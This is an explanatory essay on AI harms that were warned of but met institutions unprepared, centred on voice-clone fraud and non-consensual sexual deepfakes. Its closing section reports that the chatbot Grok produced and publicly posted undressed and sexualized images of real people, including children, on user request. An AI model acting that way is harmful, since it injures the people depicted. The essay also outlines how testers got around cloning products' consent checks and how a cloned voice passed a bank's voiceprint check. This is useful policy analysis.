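# AI developments that were predicted but still caught institutions unprepared

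## What counts as predicted and what counts as unprepared

A predictable surprise is a damaging event that some people in or around an organization saw coming but the organization did not act on in time. The term comes from Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, whose 2004 book *Predictable Surprises* took the September 11, 2001 attacks and the collapse of the energy company Enron as its main cases. More recent candidates include fraud using AI-cloned voices and AI systems that find software flaws attackers can use. Researchers had described both dangers in print by early 2018. Whether banks, software makers and regulators were unprepared for them depends on the substance and timing of the warnings and on what anyone could have done with them.

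### Recognition, priority and mobilization

Bazerman, in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006), defined a predictable surprise as an event that takes an organization by surprise "despite leaders' prior awareness of all of the information necessary to anticipate" it. The 2004 book has a stricter definition, which Irons (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise*, quotes as requiring that leaders "unquestionably had all the data and insight they needed" and still failed to prevent the crisis. Hardly any event would meet that definition if it were taken literally, and Bazerman does not take it literally. He concedes that nobody knew before September 11 that terrorists would attack New York and Washington with four airliners, but the weakness in airline security was known. In 1994 hijackers had tried to fly an Air France plane into the Eiffel Tower, and in 1995 the US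 government learned of a failed plot to hijack eleven American airliners at once. Government auditors and a commission under Vice President Al Gore had also described the lax screening at airports.

The looser definition requires only that *some* people in or around the organization saw the event coming. It suits AI better because the people who gave warnings often worked outside the institutions that needed those warnings. Calling an event a predictable surprise in this sense is also a weaker criticism of the organization, because its leaders may never have heard the warning.

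Irons takes four traits from the book: leaders know that a problem exists and will not solve itself; members of the organization realize that it is getting worse; fixing it costs a lot now and brings no immediate benefit; and people prefer to leave a working arrangement alone, while minorities with something to lose resist change. Bazerman puts the cost of sealing every cockpit door in the US fleet before September 2001 at about $1 billion. If the doors had worked, airlines would have spent that money to prevent an attack that nobody would ever have seen.

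Even in the standard cases, people disagree about how closely a warning must match the event. In 2001 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ranked a hurricane in New Orleans among the three most likely and most catastrophic disasters facing the United States. After Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005, Louisiana's governor said that no one had predicted the levees would fail the way they did. Irons answers that every agency concerned knew water could pour over the levees in a Category 3 storm, and that the Army Corps of Engineers had known since the early 1980s that the levees might also break.

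Bazerman and Watkins divide prevention into three tasks, and an organization can fail at any of them. It has to recognize the threat, give it priority over other business, and mobilize money, people and authority against it. On Bazerman's reading the Clinton administration recognized the danger to aviation and did not give it priority, while the Bush administration that followed failed to recognize it. Climate change shows a failure at the last step: Clinton and Gore may well have recognized the problem and ranked it high, but Congress had not, so the administration could mobilize nothing. (Bazerman traces such failures to cognitive, organizational and political barriers.)

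Hurricane Katrina shows why a written plan is poor evidence of preparation. The federal government recognized the threat and had a plan for it, but failed to mobilize. It had completed a National Response Plan in December 2004, with an annex for catastrophes that overwhelm state and local authorities. President Bush declared an Incident of National Significance two days before the storm reached Louisiana. The Secretary of Homeland Security declared it again about 36 hours after the storm hit, but never activated the annex. FEMA's only official in New Orleans could not get headquarters to act on his reports.

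### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), published in February 2018, was the broadest early statement of how people might use AI to harm others. It noted that nobody had yet analyzed the subject comprehensively. Its 26 authors came from universities, including research institutes on catastrophic risk at Oxford and Cambridge, and from the AI laboratory OpenAI, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the security company Endgame, among others. The report grew out of a February 2017 workshop at Oxford for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism, and a further year of research, though not every participant endorsed every finding.

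*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers only technologies that already existed, at least as early demonstrations, or were plausible within five years, which means by about February 2023. It considers only deliberate attacks on the security of a person, an organization or a society. It excludes mass unemployment and races between developers that cut corners on safety. By implication, it also excludes students who hand in machine-written essays, since they are not attacking anyone.

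Brundage and colleagues reasoned from general properties of AI to changes in the threats. A trained system can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and copies of it can repeat the task many times over. New methods spread quickly because researchers publish them and others reproduce them in days or weeks. Automation also lets an attacker stay anonymous and far from the victim. In spear phishing, for example, a criminal writes a message tailored to one victim, often posing as a friend or colleague. This works better than generic phishing, but somebody skilled has to research each target, which limits how many people an attacker can reach. Software that does the research and writing removes much of that limit, so more people can carry out the attack, and they can aim it at victims who were not worth the effort before. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to expand existing threats,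 introduce new ones, and make attacks typically more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace. They grouped the dangers as digital, physical and political, and their summary lists speech synthesis for impersonation, automated hacking, targeted propaganda and manipulated video.

They made four recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate malicious uses.
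- Researchers and engineers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence their priorities and norms, and contact the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application.
- The field should find best practices in areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, and import them where they fit.
- More kinds of people, and more experts from the fields affected, should join the discussion.

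As worded in the summary, none of the four recommendations names an agency, sets a date or defines compliance, so a ministry could have agreed with all of them in 2018 without changing anything.

### Four kinds of prediction

People use the word "prediction" for at least four kinds of statement, and an institution can do different things with each.

Brundage and colleagues wrote several *scenarios*, short stories of how an attack might go. In one, criminals use machine learning to find software flaws and spread ransomware to hundreds of millions of devices. In another, an assassin sneaks a cleaning robot carrying a bomb into a ministry, where the robot recognizes the finance minister and explodes. Brundage and colleagues stated that the scenarios "are not intended to be definitive forecasts", that some might prove technically impossible within five years, and that others might be possible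 and never happen. Staff can rehearse a scenario to find out who would have to decide what, and a rehearsal might have exposed the confusion over FEMA's annex. But a scenario doesn't give them a reason to spend a particular sum by a particular year.

A *probability with a date* supplies that reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank's advisers put the chance of a $20 million impersonation fraud within three years at 10 percent. The expected loss is $2 million, so a check that costs $1 million and would stop the fraud is worth buying. At 4 percent, the expected loss is $800,000 and the check is not worth buying. The bank may disagree with the estimate, but it has a specific figure to dispute. This works only if the harm is specific and the date is near. The 2018 report cites a survey in which most AI researchers thought it more likely than not that within fifty years machines would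 outperform people at every task surveyed. No agency could have drawn up a budget from that forecast, even though it gave a probability and a date.

An *extrapolated trend* projects past measurements into the future. The best systems on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, had gone from about 70 percent correct to 98 percent in roughly five years, passing a human benchmark of 95 percent. Artificial faces had gone from crude in 2014 to nearly indistinguishable from photographs in 2017. A trend can give an institution an approximate date by which to be ready, provided that the quantity measured bears on the harm. Brundage and colleagues cautioned that much of robotics had barely improved over the same decade, and that researchers pick certain tasks partly because they are tractable, so fast progress on them may not carry over to others.

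The last kind is the *general alarm*, such as a warning that AI will make attacks worse or threaten democracy. It may be true, and it may persuade a director to assign someone to watch the field. But it includes no specific harm to guard against and no date, and almost nothing that happened afterwards could prove it wrong.

An institution can plan on a dated probability of a named harm and, with more risk, on a trend. Few of the early public statements about AI misuse took either form, and many were scenarios with a trend behind them. The 2018 passage on voices is typical. It said that systems that imitate a person's speech had improved markedly, that companies were already selling the technology, and that there was "no obvious reason" why the results could not become indistinguishable from real recordings and open new ways to impersonate people. This counts as a *specific warning*, meaning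 a dated public statement that names a capability and the harm it would make possible, but planners would still have to estimate when the harm might occur and how likely it was.

### Four dates and two intervals

Four dates make it possible to compare one case with another.

- *First specific public warning*: the day on which someone published a statement that meets the definition just given.
- *First working demonstration*: the day on which someone showed in public that the capability works.
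- *First documented harm*: the day of the earliest damage that a court, an agency, a journalist or a researcher has put on record.
- *First binding response in force*: the day from which somebody had to obey a law, rule, standard or internal requirement aimed at the harm. Advice and statements of concern do not count, and neither does a statute that has passed but not yet taken effect.

The *warning lead* is the time from the warning to the harm, and the *response lag* is the time from the harm to the binding response. In a hypothetical case, a researcher publishes a warning in January 2018, the first victim loses money in March 2020, and a rule takes effect in September 2023. The lead is 26 months and the lag is 42 months.

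Inaction is harder to excuse after someone has demonstrated the technique, because officials no longer have only an argument to go on. If the demonstration came in January 2019, 12 months into a 26-month lead, officials could have seen the technique work during the remaining 14 months.

Even a long lead may be too short. If the rule-makers in this example had started work on the day of the warning and had still needed 42 months, the rule would have taken effect in July 2021, 16 months after the first harm. To finish in time, they would have had to start earlier and work faster than they did. The lag is negative if a rule takes effect before any harm occurs. For example, a rule that took effect in December 2019 would have a lag of minus three months.

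Both intervals depend on when someone noticed the first case. Fraud victims often keep quiet, and if an unreported case had occurred in September 2019, the true lead would be 20 months and the true lag 48 months. The intervals also measure only speed, so a weak rule ends the lag just as a strong one does.

### Hindsight

Anyone who lists ignored warnings already knows how things turned out, and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that such knowledge can affect judgment. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes three experiments with students at two Israeli universities. In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. One group was not told the result. For each of the other four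 groups, the text ended with a sentence giving a different one of the outcomes as the actual result, which was true for only one group.

In one version, students who weren't told the outcome gave the British a 33.8 percent chance of victory, while those told that the British had won gave them 57.2 percent. Students told, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent among those told no outcome. In all 24 such comparisons, students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than students who weren't, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also affected which facts students thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won thought it important that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who believed they had lost thought it rather irrelevant.

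In the second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and the average shift was still 9.2 points. In the third, he asked students to guess the answers of others who did not know the result, and the average shift was 8.7 points. A related study found the same effect in people's memories of their own predictions. People estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When later asked to recall their estimates, they remembered higher figures than they had given for events they believed had happened.

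FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful later replication of the work and two failures. Chen and colleagues reran the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a shift of 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Studies in 2024 and 2025 did not find the bias. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its fame suggests, but the large replication makes the effect hard to dismiss.

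For a history of warnings, the change in what seems relevant matters more than the ten points. A reader who opens the 2018 report today will notice the sentence on imitated voices and skim over the cleaning robot, but the report presented both alongside dozens of other possibilities. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who studied the surprise at Pearl Harbor, as saying that a signal "is always crystal clear" after the event but obscure and open to conflicting readings before it. Fischhoff thought it unfair to blame people for errors in fallible systems without also doing something to improve those systems. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) treats the bias as a form of overconfidence, in which people who find the past unsurprising underestimate how much they have to learn and may face more surprises as a result.

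### The warnings nobody remembers

The second objection is that the list is made by searching for warnings about events that happened, and nobody does the same search for events that didn't. *On Warning*, a CIA essay on intelligence work, describes how people search the record after an event to find out whether top officials had been warned. Often they had been, sometimes repeatedly.

Suppose an agency receives 100 warnings, ignores all of them, and 10 turn out to be right. Whether the agency was foolish depends on what the precautions and the disasters cost. If each precaution costs the same and would have worked, acting on all 100 warnings saves money only if the average disaster costs more than ten precautions. A historian who starts from the disasters will see the 10 correct warnings but not the 90 false ones, so the agency will look foolish.

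Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy, a former director at the National Security Council, tried to sort good warnings from bad in their 2017 book *Warnings*. They studied seven disasters that an expert had predicted without being heeded, and called such experts Cassandras, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies no one believed. From these cases they built a "Cassandra Coefficient", which covers the person warning, the issue, the decision-makers and the critics, as Clarke explained in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*. A 2017 review from National Defense University Press counts 24 factors, including an event that has never happened before, responsibility spread over too many people, decision-makers who lack the expertise to follow the data, and a predictor with an off-putting personality. In a talk covered by MIT News, Clarke also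 gave a test for the experts themselves, saying that the real ones hand their data to colleagues and ask to be proved wrong.

Much of this explains well why people ignore warnings, but it is less useful for picking out the true ones. A factor helps with that only if it is more common among true warnings than among false ones, and seven true warnings cannot establish that. If four in five true warnings concern something unprecedented, and so do four in five false ones, that factor does not help to tell them apart. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2018) tried the Coefficient on Bernard Madoff, the financier whose fraud was one of the book's cases, and found that it would have given the warnings about him somewhat low priority. He allowed that the book would probably have scored the factors differently, but it is a problem for a scoring method if different people score the same case differently.

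In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Allan Mazur examined both true and false alarms about the supposed health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. Anderson's review, which has the same title, mentions two alarms that preceded Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a false one over cranberries treated with weedkiller and a true one over thalidomide. Mazur offered some general rules for estimating the odds that a new charge is valid, but Anderson comments that odds are a poor guide to any particular case because such disputes take place at the edge of what scientists know.

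Three rules partly answer these objections. First, a warning counts only if it appears in a dated source, which rules out what people remember having thought. Second, it has to name the harm, so that nobody can fit a general alarm to whatever happened later. Third, failed warnings must be counted along with successful ones. No register of all failed warnings about AI exists, but one can score every warning in a single document. The 2018 report, for example, lists eight kinds of digital attack among its scenarios, and those that never came to much deserve as much attention as the rest.

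Warnings that people heeded are hard to classify, even in a careful count. If a precaution works, the harm does not occur, and the warning can look like a false alarm. Bazerman observes that leaders seldom get credit for avoiding a disaster the public never knew was coming. Researchers can distinguish an averted harm from a mistaken forecast only by finding the precaution and showing that it prevented the harm.

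## Cloned voices in fraud and impersonation

Voice cloning produces speech in a particular person's voice from a sample of recordings. The first well-documented fraud came a little over two years after a stage demonstration of the technology in 2016, and almost five more years passed before a US regulator had a rule on voice cloning in force. Between the demonstration and the rule, officials publicly described the likely scams in some detail.

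### How cloning works

Many cloning systems combine three neural networks. The first, an encoder, reduces a sample of speech to a few hundred numbers that describe how the speaker sounds, regardless of the words spoken. The second uses those numbers and a written text to predict a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is over time. The third turns the spectrogram into audible sound. Training these networks on recordings of many people is expensive, but a developer does it only once. To add a voice later, the system needs only enough speech for the encoder to place the new speaker among the voices in its training data.

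The amount of recorded speech needed to clone a voice fell quickly. In November 2016 the software company Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a program that let a user add words to a recording in the speaker's voice by typing them. It needed about 20 minutes of speech, and Adobe never released it. In April 2017 Lyrebird, a startup in Montreal, said that one minute was enough and published imitations of Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. By January 2020 less than five seconds could be enough, according to *You Don't Say* (2020), the program of a workshop at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. These figures aren't based on a common standard of quality, so the fall from 20 minutes to five seconds is only a rough measure of progress.

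### What the warnings contained

Lyrebird itself warned on its website in April 2017 that criminals could use such technology for fraud and other kinds of identity theft. Brundage and colleagues followed in February 2018 with their passage on imitated voices. Neither warning included a date or probability.

In the program for its January 28, 2020 workshop, the FTC named two existing scams that voice cloning might make harder to recognize. In one, the "grandparent scam", an elderly person gets a call from a supposed grandchild who urgently needs cash. In the other, an employee gets an order from a supposed superior to wire money to a vendor.

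Mona Sedky, a computer-crime attorney at the Justice Department, said criminals had tended to avoid talking to victims because conversation leaves evidence, takes time and requires a skill many of them lack. VentureBeat cited the example of a foreigner whose accent would give him away. Voice cloning makes the impersonation easier and cheaper to repeat. According to MeriTalk, Sedky called criminal uses "almost guaranteed" and predicted more grandparent scams and more business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment.

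Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, spoke at the opening, and Patrick Traynor of the University of Florida described the state of the technology. The panels included a hospital director, an actors' union, a voice-synthesis startup, Microsoft, several academics and a contractor for the military research agency DARPA. Their proposals were sensible and mostly voluntary. John Costello of Boston Children's Hospital wanted an audio fingerprint in every generated voice. Ashish Jaiman of Microsoft said the company's customers had to show that a speaker had agreed before they could clone the voice. Other panelists worked on software to detect fakes. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Albany, thought that within five years consumers would have heard enough fakes to develop "some kind of immune system".

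The workshop had no speakers from banks, telephone companies or telecommunications regulators, which would have had to carry out much of any defense. In Bazerman and Watkins's terms, the FTC had recognized the threat, but its next step suggests that it gave the threat a lower priority. In November 2023, 46 months after the workshop, it announced a contest for ideas against harmful voice cloning. The FTC's *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024) named four winners the following April.

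### From one company to a state's voters

The first well-documented fraud occurred ten months before the workshop. In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed to be the chief executive of its German parent company. He recognized the voice's slight accent and melody, and sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. The criminals then moved the money to Mexico and other places. He grew suspicious only when they called to ask for a second payment. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, described the case to *The Wall Street Journal* that August. No one has published a recording, so the claim that software produced the voice depends on the insurer's account. In September 2019 the security company Symantec said it knew of at least three such frauds.

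In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received an automated call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the state's primary. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the call. He paid a magician $150 to make the recording with ElevenLabs, which offered voice cloning from $5 a month (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, 2025).

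Officials were the next prominent targets. In May 2025 the FBI warned that since April people had been posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. In June someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal, and left voice messages for at least two of them. Officials said the attempts failed. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* cited the episode as evidence that cloning could threaten national security.

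Nobody knows how much money cloned voices have cost. The closest official figure is in the *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That category includes chatbot-written messages, fake profiles and fake videos as well as cloned voices. AARP put older Americans' share of the losses at $352 million.

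| Type of crime, 2025 | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | All reported losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

The FBI counts distress calls, including grandparent scams, as confidence fraud, and put losses from these calls at just over $5 million. By these figures, the two frauds that Sedky singled out in 2020 account for about 4 percent of AI-related losses. Investment fraud, which she is not reported to have stressed, accounts for 71 percent. The true amounts are surely higher, because victims who never suspect a clone will not mention AI in their complaints, and the FBI notes that many investors do not realize how far AI was involved.

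The FTC (2026) recorded $3.5 billion in reported losses to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times the figure for 2020. Voice cloning became cheap in those years, but the total includes scams that did not use AI, so we cannot tell from it how much of the rise cloning caused.

### Whether listeners can tell

Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from two recorded prompts each, then tested the clones on 604 people. In the first study, 304 listeners, who were not told that some voices might be artificial, heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener heard one person in about 80 percent of the pairs. When the clips came from two real speakers who sounded similar, the median was 11 percent, so listeners were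 not answering "same" every time.

In the second study, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and classified it as real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices, which is better than guessing but of little use as a defense. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 1,000 calls to a company's finance department use a clone. At these rates, staff who relied on hearing alone would catch about six of the ten and wrongly suspect about 323 honest callers.

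Listeners came even closer to guessing in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). Fifty British listeners heard 40 human voices and 40 clones, each reading one sentence. They judged 58 percent of the clones and 62 percent of the real voices to be human, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Another 50 listeners heard the same clips mixed with 40 AI voices that copied nobody in particular. They judged 70 percent of the clones and 72 percent of the real voices to be human, but only 39 percent of the generic voices. The test was hard partly because Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which took away some of the clues.

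Both teams used strangers' voices. A grandmother has known her grandson's voice for years and might notice a fault that a stranger would miss. But she would also be frightened, listening over a telephone, and have no reason to suspect a machine. Neither experiment shows which effect is stronger.

The immune system Lyu described had not appeared by January 2025, when his five years ended. In one large experiment described in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), showing people examples beforehand helped only slightly. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not make their answers more accurate. Listeners may well have gained some experience since 2020, but the clones also improved.

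### Consent checks in cloning products

If people cannot tell that a voice is cloned, the company that sells the software can still make cloning harder. Jaiman described a check for this purpose in 2020. In 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six products lacked basic steps against cloning without permission. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required users to tick a box declaring that the speaker had agreed, NBC Miami reported. Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but the testers got around this by playing an existing one through a computer. Descript required the speaker to read a specific consent statement, which was the most effective check of the six, though someone could fake the statement with a clone made using another company's software.

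Speechify has since asked users to read a script. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for state and federal authorities, reports that the software did not check whether the words matched and that users could skip the script by uploading a 5-to-60-second audio file. The students cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the New Hampshire message. The complaint is an advocate's document, but anyone with an account could repeat that test. Descript's check shows that a stronger safeguard was feasible. The other companies had a commercial reason not to add one, since every extra step loses customers.

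### The two American rules

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service, acted first. On February 8, 2024, less than three weeks after the New Hampshire call, it released the ruling *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), which classed AI-generated voices as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The FCC (2024) announced that the ruling took effect immediately and would give state attorneys general new tools.

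The announcement also exaggerated by stating that AI voices in robocalls were now illegal. The law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) that such calls remain lawful if they follow the rules that already applied to recorded messages, such as the need for consent. The ruling places duties on callers but does not require voice-cloning companies to check consent, and a statute about telephone calls is a poor fit for voice messages on Signal.

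The FTC's impersonation rule took effect in April 2024. It prohibits posing as a government agency or a business by any technique, and lets the FTC seek refunds and civil penalties in federal court. By June 2026 the FTC had brought a dozen cases under the rule and obtained over $70 million for consumers. The cases it named involved fake tax agencies, health insurance, debt relief and money-making schemes, and its summaries of them did not mention cloned voices.

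The rule does not cover a caller who poses as a grandson. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, and asked whether it should also hold companies responsible for supplying the means, which could have included cloning services. The FTC held an informal hearing on January 17, 2025, according to *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, by the consumer group Truth in Advertising. Later that year Consumer Reports petitioned the FTC to "recommence" the work, but in June 2026 the FTC still described the rule as one about government and business impersonation. The grandson scam, the workshop's first example of a likely scam, was therefore still outside the rule more than six years after the workshop.

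### Voice as a password

Several banks let customers use their voices to verify their identity over the phone. The bank's software converts the caller's speech into a set of numbers, much as the encoder in a cloning system does, and accepts the caller if those numbers are close enough to the ones on file. A clone that accurately reproduces the vocal features these numbers represent is therefore likely to pass. Customers cannot change a stolen voice as they could a stolen password, and many have put recordings of themselves online.

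At the 2020 workshop, Sedky had discussed using a cloned voice to get into an account. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used his date of birth and an AI copy of his voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank. That November, VentureBeat gave stealing a voice to get through a bank's telephone line as an example of what the FTC's contest should prevent. Yet in July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a conference at the Federal Reserve that some financial institutions still accepted voiceprints, and called the practice crazy.

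Banks can reply that voice is seldom the only check and that a thief also needs the customer's details. This is a fair defense where the other checks are strong, but some details, such as a date of birth, are easy to find. Neither the FCC's ruling nor the FTC's rule requires banks to stop using voice passwords.

### Whether existing law was enough

Regulators can answer the charge that they were late by pointing out that fraud was already illegal, whatever voice the criminal used. Sedky made this argument in 2020, saying that prosecutors could clearly use federal identity and access-device fraud statutes against someone who used a cloned voice to get into an account, but that it was an open question whether acquiring the clone without permission was a crime. The FCC's ruling also interpreted an old law, and JD Supra noted that the agency had suggested the same reading in November 2023.

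The New Hampshire case partly supports them. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under an existing law against faking caller ID, and Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, paid $1 million. State prosecutors also used existing law to charge Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025.

Existing law worked less well for recovering money. In 2021 the Supreme Court removed the FTC's main way of getting refunds for victims through the federal courts. The impersonation rule restored it for one class of fraud. Fraud law also doesn't help much when nobody can find the criminal, and investigators publicly identified no suspect in the British case.

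Banks, telephone companies and software companies are much easier to find, and some defenses at that level work even if nobody recognizes the clone. An employee can call the supposed executive back on a known number. The FBI has a team, set up in 2018, that asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers. In 2025 it stopped $679 million, or 58 percent, of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 incidents. But that equals only about 3 percent of the $21 billion that Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* (2026) gives as the year's total cost of cybercrime to Americans. The regulators were right that the frauds were already crimes, but that did not give these companies a duty to prevent them.

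### The four dates

- *First specific public warning*: April 2017, in Lyrebird's statement about its own technology. The 2018 report followed ten months later.
- *First working demonstration*: November 2016, when Adobe showed VoCo.
- *First documented harm*: March 2019, the fraud on the British energy firm.
- *First binding response in force*: February 8, 2024, the FCC's ruling. This is the American date. China had rules on labeling AI-made media by January 2020, but VentureBeat's account of them concerns fake news, not telephone fraud.

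The warning lead was 23 months, or 13 counting from the 2018 report, and the response lag was 59 months. Legal work took up little of that lag. Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that the FCC opened its inquiry into AI and unwanted calls in mid-November 2023. The FCC issued the ruling twelve weeks later, and the New Hampshire call probably sped it up. At the same pace, an inquiry opened on the day of the FTC's workshop would have produced a ruling in April 2020.

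## Sexual images of real people made without consent

Sexual deepfakes caused harm before the first public warning about them, whereas the first public warning about voice cloning came almost two years before the first documented fraud. A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The word comes from a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" and posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses in late 2017. Within a year, legal scholars had predicted that the tools would become easy to use and spread widely. They did, and by 2023 pupils were using them to make sexual deepfakes of classmates. The first federal US law against publishing such images followed in May 2025.

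### The first forum and the first count

The Reddit user opened a forum under his username on November 2, 2017, according to *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019). Samantha Cole of the website Motherboard published the first in-depth article about him that December. By mid-January 2018, as Cole recalled in VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, forum members had written FakeApp, a program that let people with little technical skill use the method. Users were already targeting private citizens as well as celebrities, and some shared fake videos of their high school girlfriends, according to VICE's *The toxic online culture of AI-assisted porn*. Reddit removed the forum on February 7, 2018, and its members went elsewhere.

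Many early commentators treated the pornography mainly as a sign of something else to come. Engadget's *Fake porn is the new fake news, and the internet isn't ready* (January 30, 2018) presented it as the next stage of political misinformation. That July, the law professors Chesney and Citron made a much fuller case in *Deep Fakes* (2018). They argued that a dangerous technology spreads slowly only if it needs something scarce and tangible, such as enriched uranium. Deepfakes needed only knowledge, much of it already published, so they concluded that tools anyone could use were sure to appear. They gave no date, but the prediction was specific and correct. However, their list of harms has two headings for individuals and nine for society, including elections, diplomacy and national security.

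In 2019, Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, counted the deepfake videos online. They found 14,678, up 84 percent from 7,964 in December 2018, and 96 percent were pornographic. The four largest sites devoted to deepfake pornography had drawn 134 million views. On the top five, every person depicted was a woman and 99 percent worked in entertainment. Ajder told Tech Times (2019) that the debate was "all about the politics or fraud" and that people were forgetting a harm that was already happening.

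Deeptrace could count only videos on the open, English-language internet. It missed anything shared in private messages and did not try to count still images, which later became the usual form in schools.

### From 250 photographs to one

The original method required separate training for each victim. One neural network, the encoder, learned to reduce pictures of a celebrity and a pornographic performer to numbers describing expression, angle and lighting. Two others, the decoders, each learned to rebuild one person's face from those numbers. The maker then ran the performer's video through the encoder and used the celebrity's decoder to draw her face with the performer's expressions.

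Making these images took many pictures of the victim, a powerful graphics processor and some skill. Chesney and Citron mention a *New York Times* reporter who tried FakeApp on himself in 2018. The result was only semi-realistic until someone with experience helped him. One online service that Ajder and colleagues examined required 250 photographs and took two days. An actress has thousands of clear pictures in circulation, but a stranger would have had trouble finding that many of most other people.

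DeepNude, an app released on June 23, 2019, needed only one photo of the victim. Its developers had trained a network on many pictures of women to replace clothing with an invented naked body, so the app needed no further training for each new victim. Each image took 30 seconds, and a version without the large watermark cost $50. Motherboard wrote about the app four days after its launch, and the rush of visitors knocked the app's website offline within a day. The creators withdrew the app, saying that "the world is not ready for DeepNude", and sold it in July for $30,000. By then other people were distributing copies, and two new websites offered a similar service from $1 a photo.

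From 2022, general image generators made these images even easier to produce. The generators learn from huge numbers of captioned pictures and can repaint part of a photograph to fit a written instruction. Developers released some as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change, so the operator of a "nudification" site no longer had to train a large model. By late 2025, a user of the social network X could make such an image with a one-sentence request to a chatbot.

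Each of these steps removed an obstacle that had protected people who weren't famous. A boy who would never collect 250 photographs of a classmate and wait two days might well spend 30 seconds on one picture from her social media account. Brundage and colleagues had expected the same effect in spear phishing. In October 2023, girls at high schools in Westfield, New Jersey, and Aledo, Texas, learned that boys at their schools had made and shared fake nude pictures of them.

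In a 2024 survey of about 1,300 American high school students by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, 15 percent knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school (*In Deep Trouble*, 2024). Hundreds of students can know of the same incident, so this figure doesn't show how many were victims. The child-protection group Thorn asked about victims more directly in a 2024 survey of 1,200 young people in the US aged 13 to 20 (*Deepfake Nudes & Young People*, 2025). About one in eight knew someone who had been targeted, and one in 17 said they had been targeted themselves, though this excludes victims who hadn't found out.

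### Grok

In late December 2025, X users discovered that they could ask Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress the person in a photograph. Grok posted the result publicly on X. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), people used it to alter images of children, undressing them and putting them in sexualized positions. Musk at first had Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and called the result "perfect", as Mike Masnick recounted on the blog Techdirt. Musk later warned that users who made illegal material would "suffer consequences".

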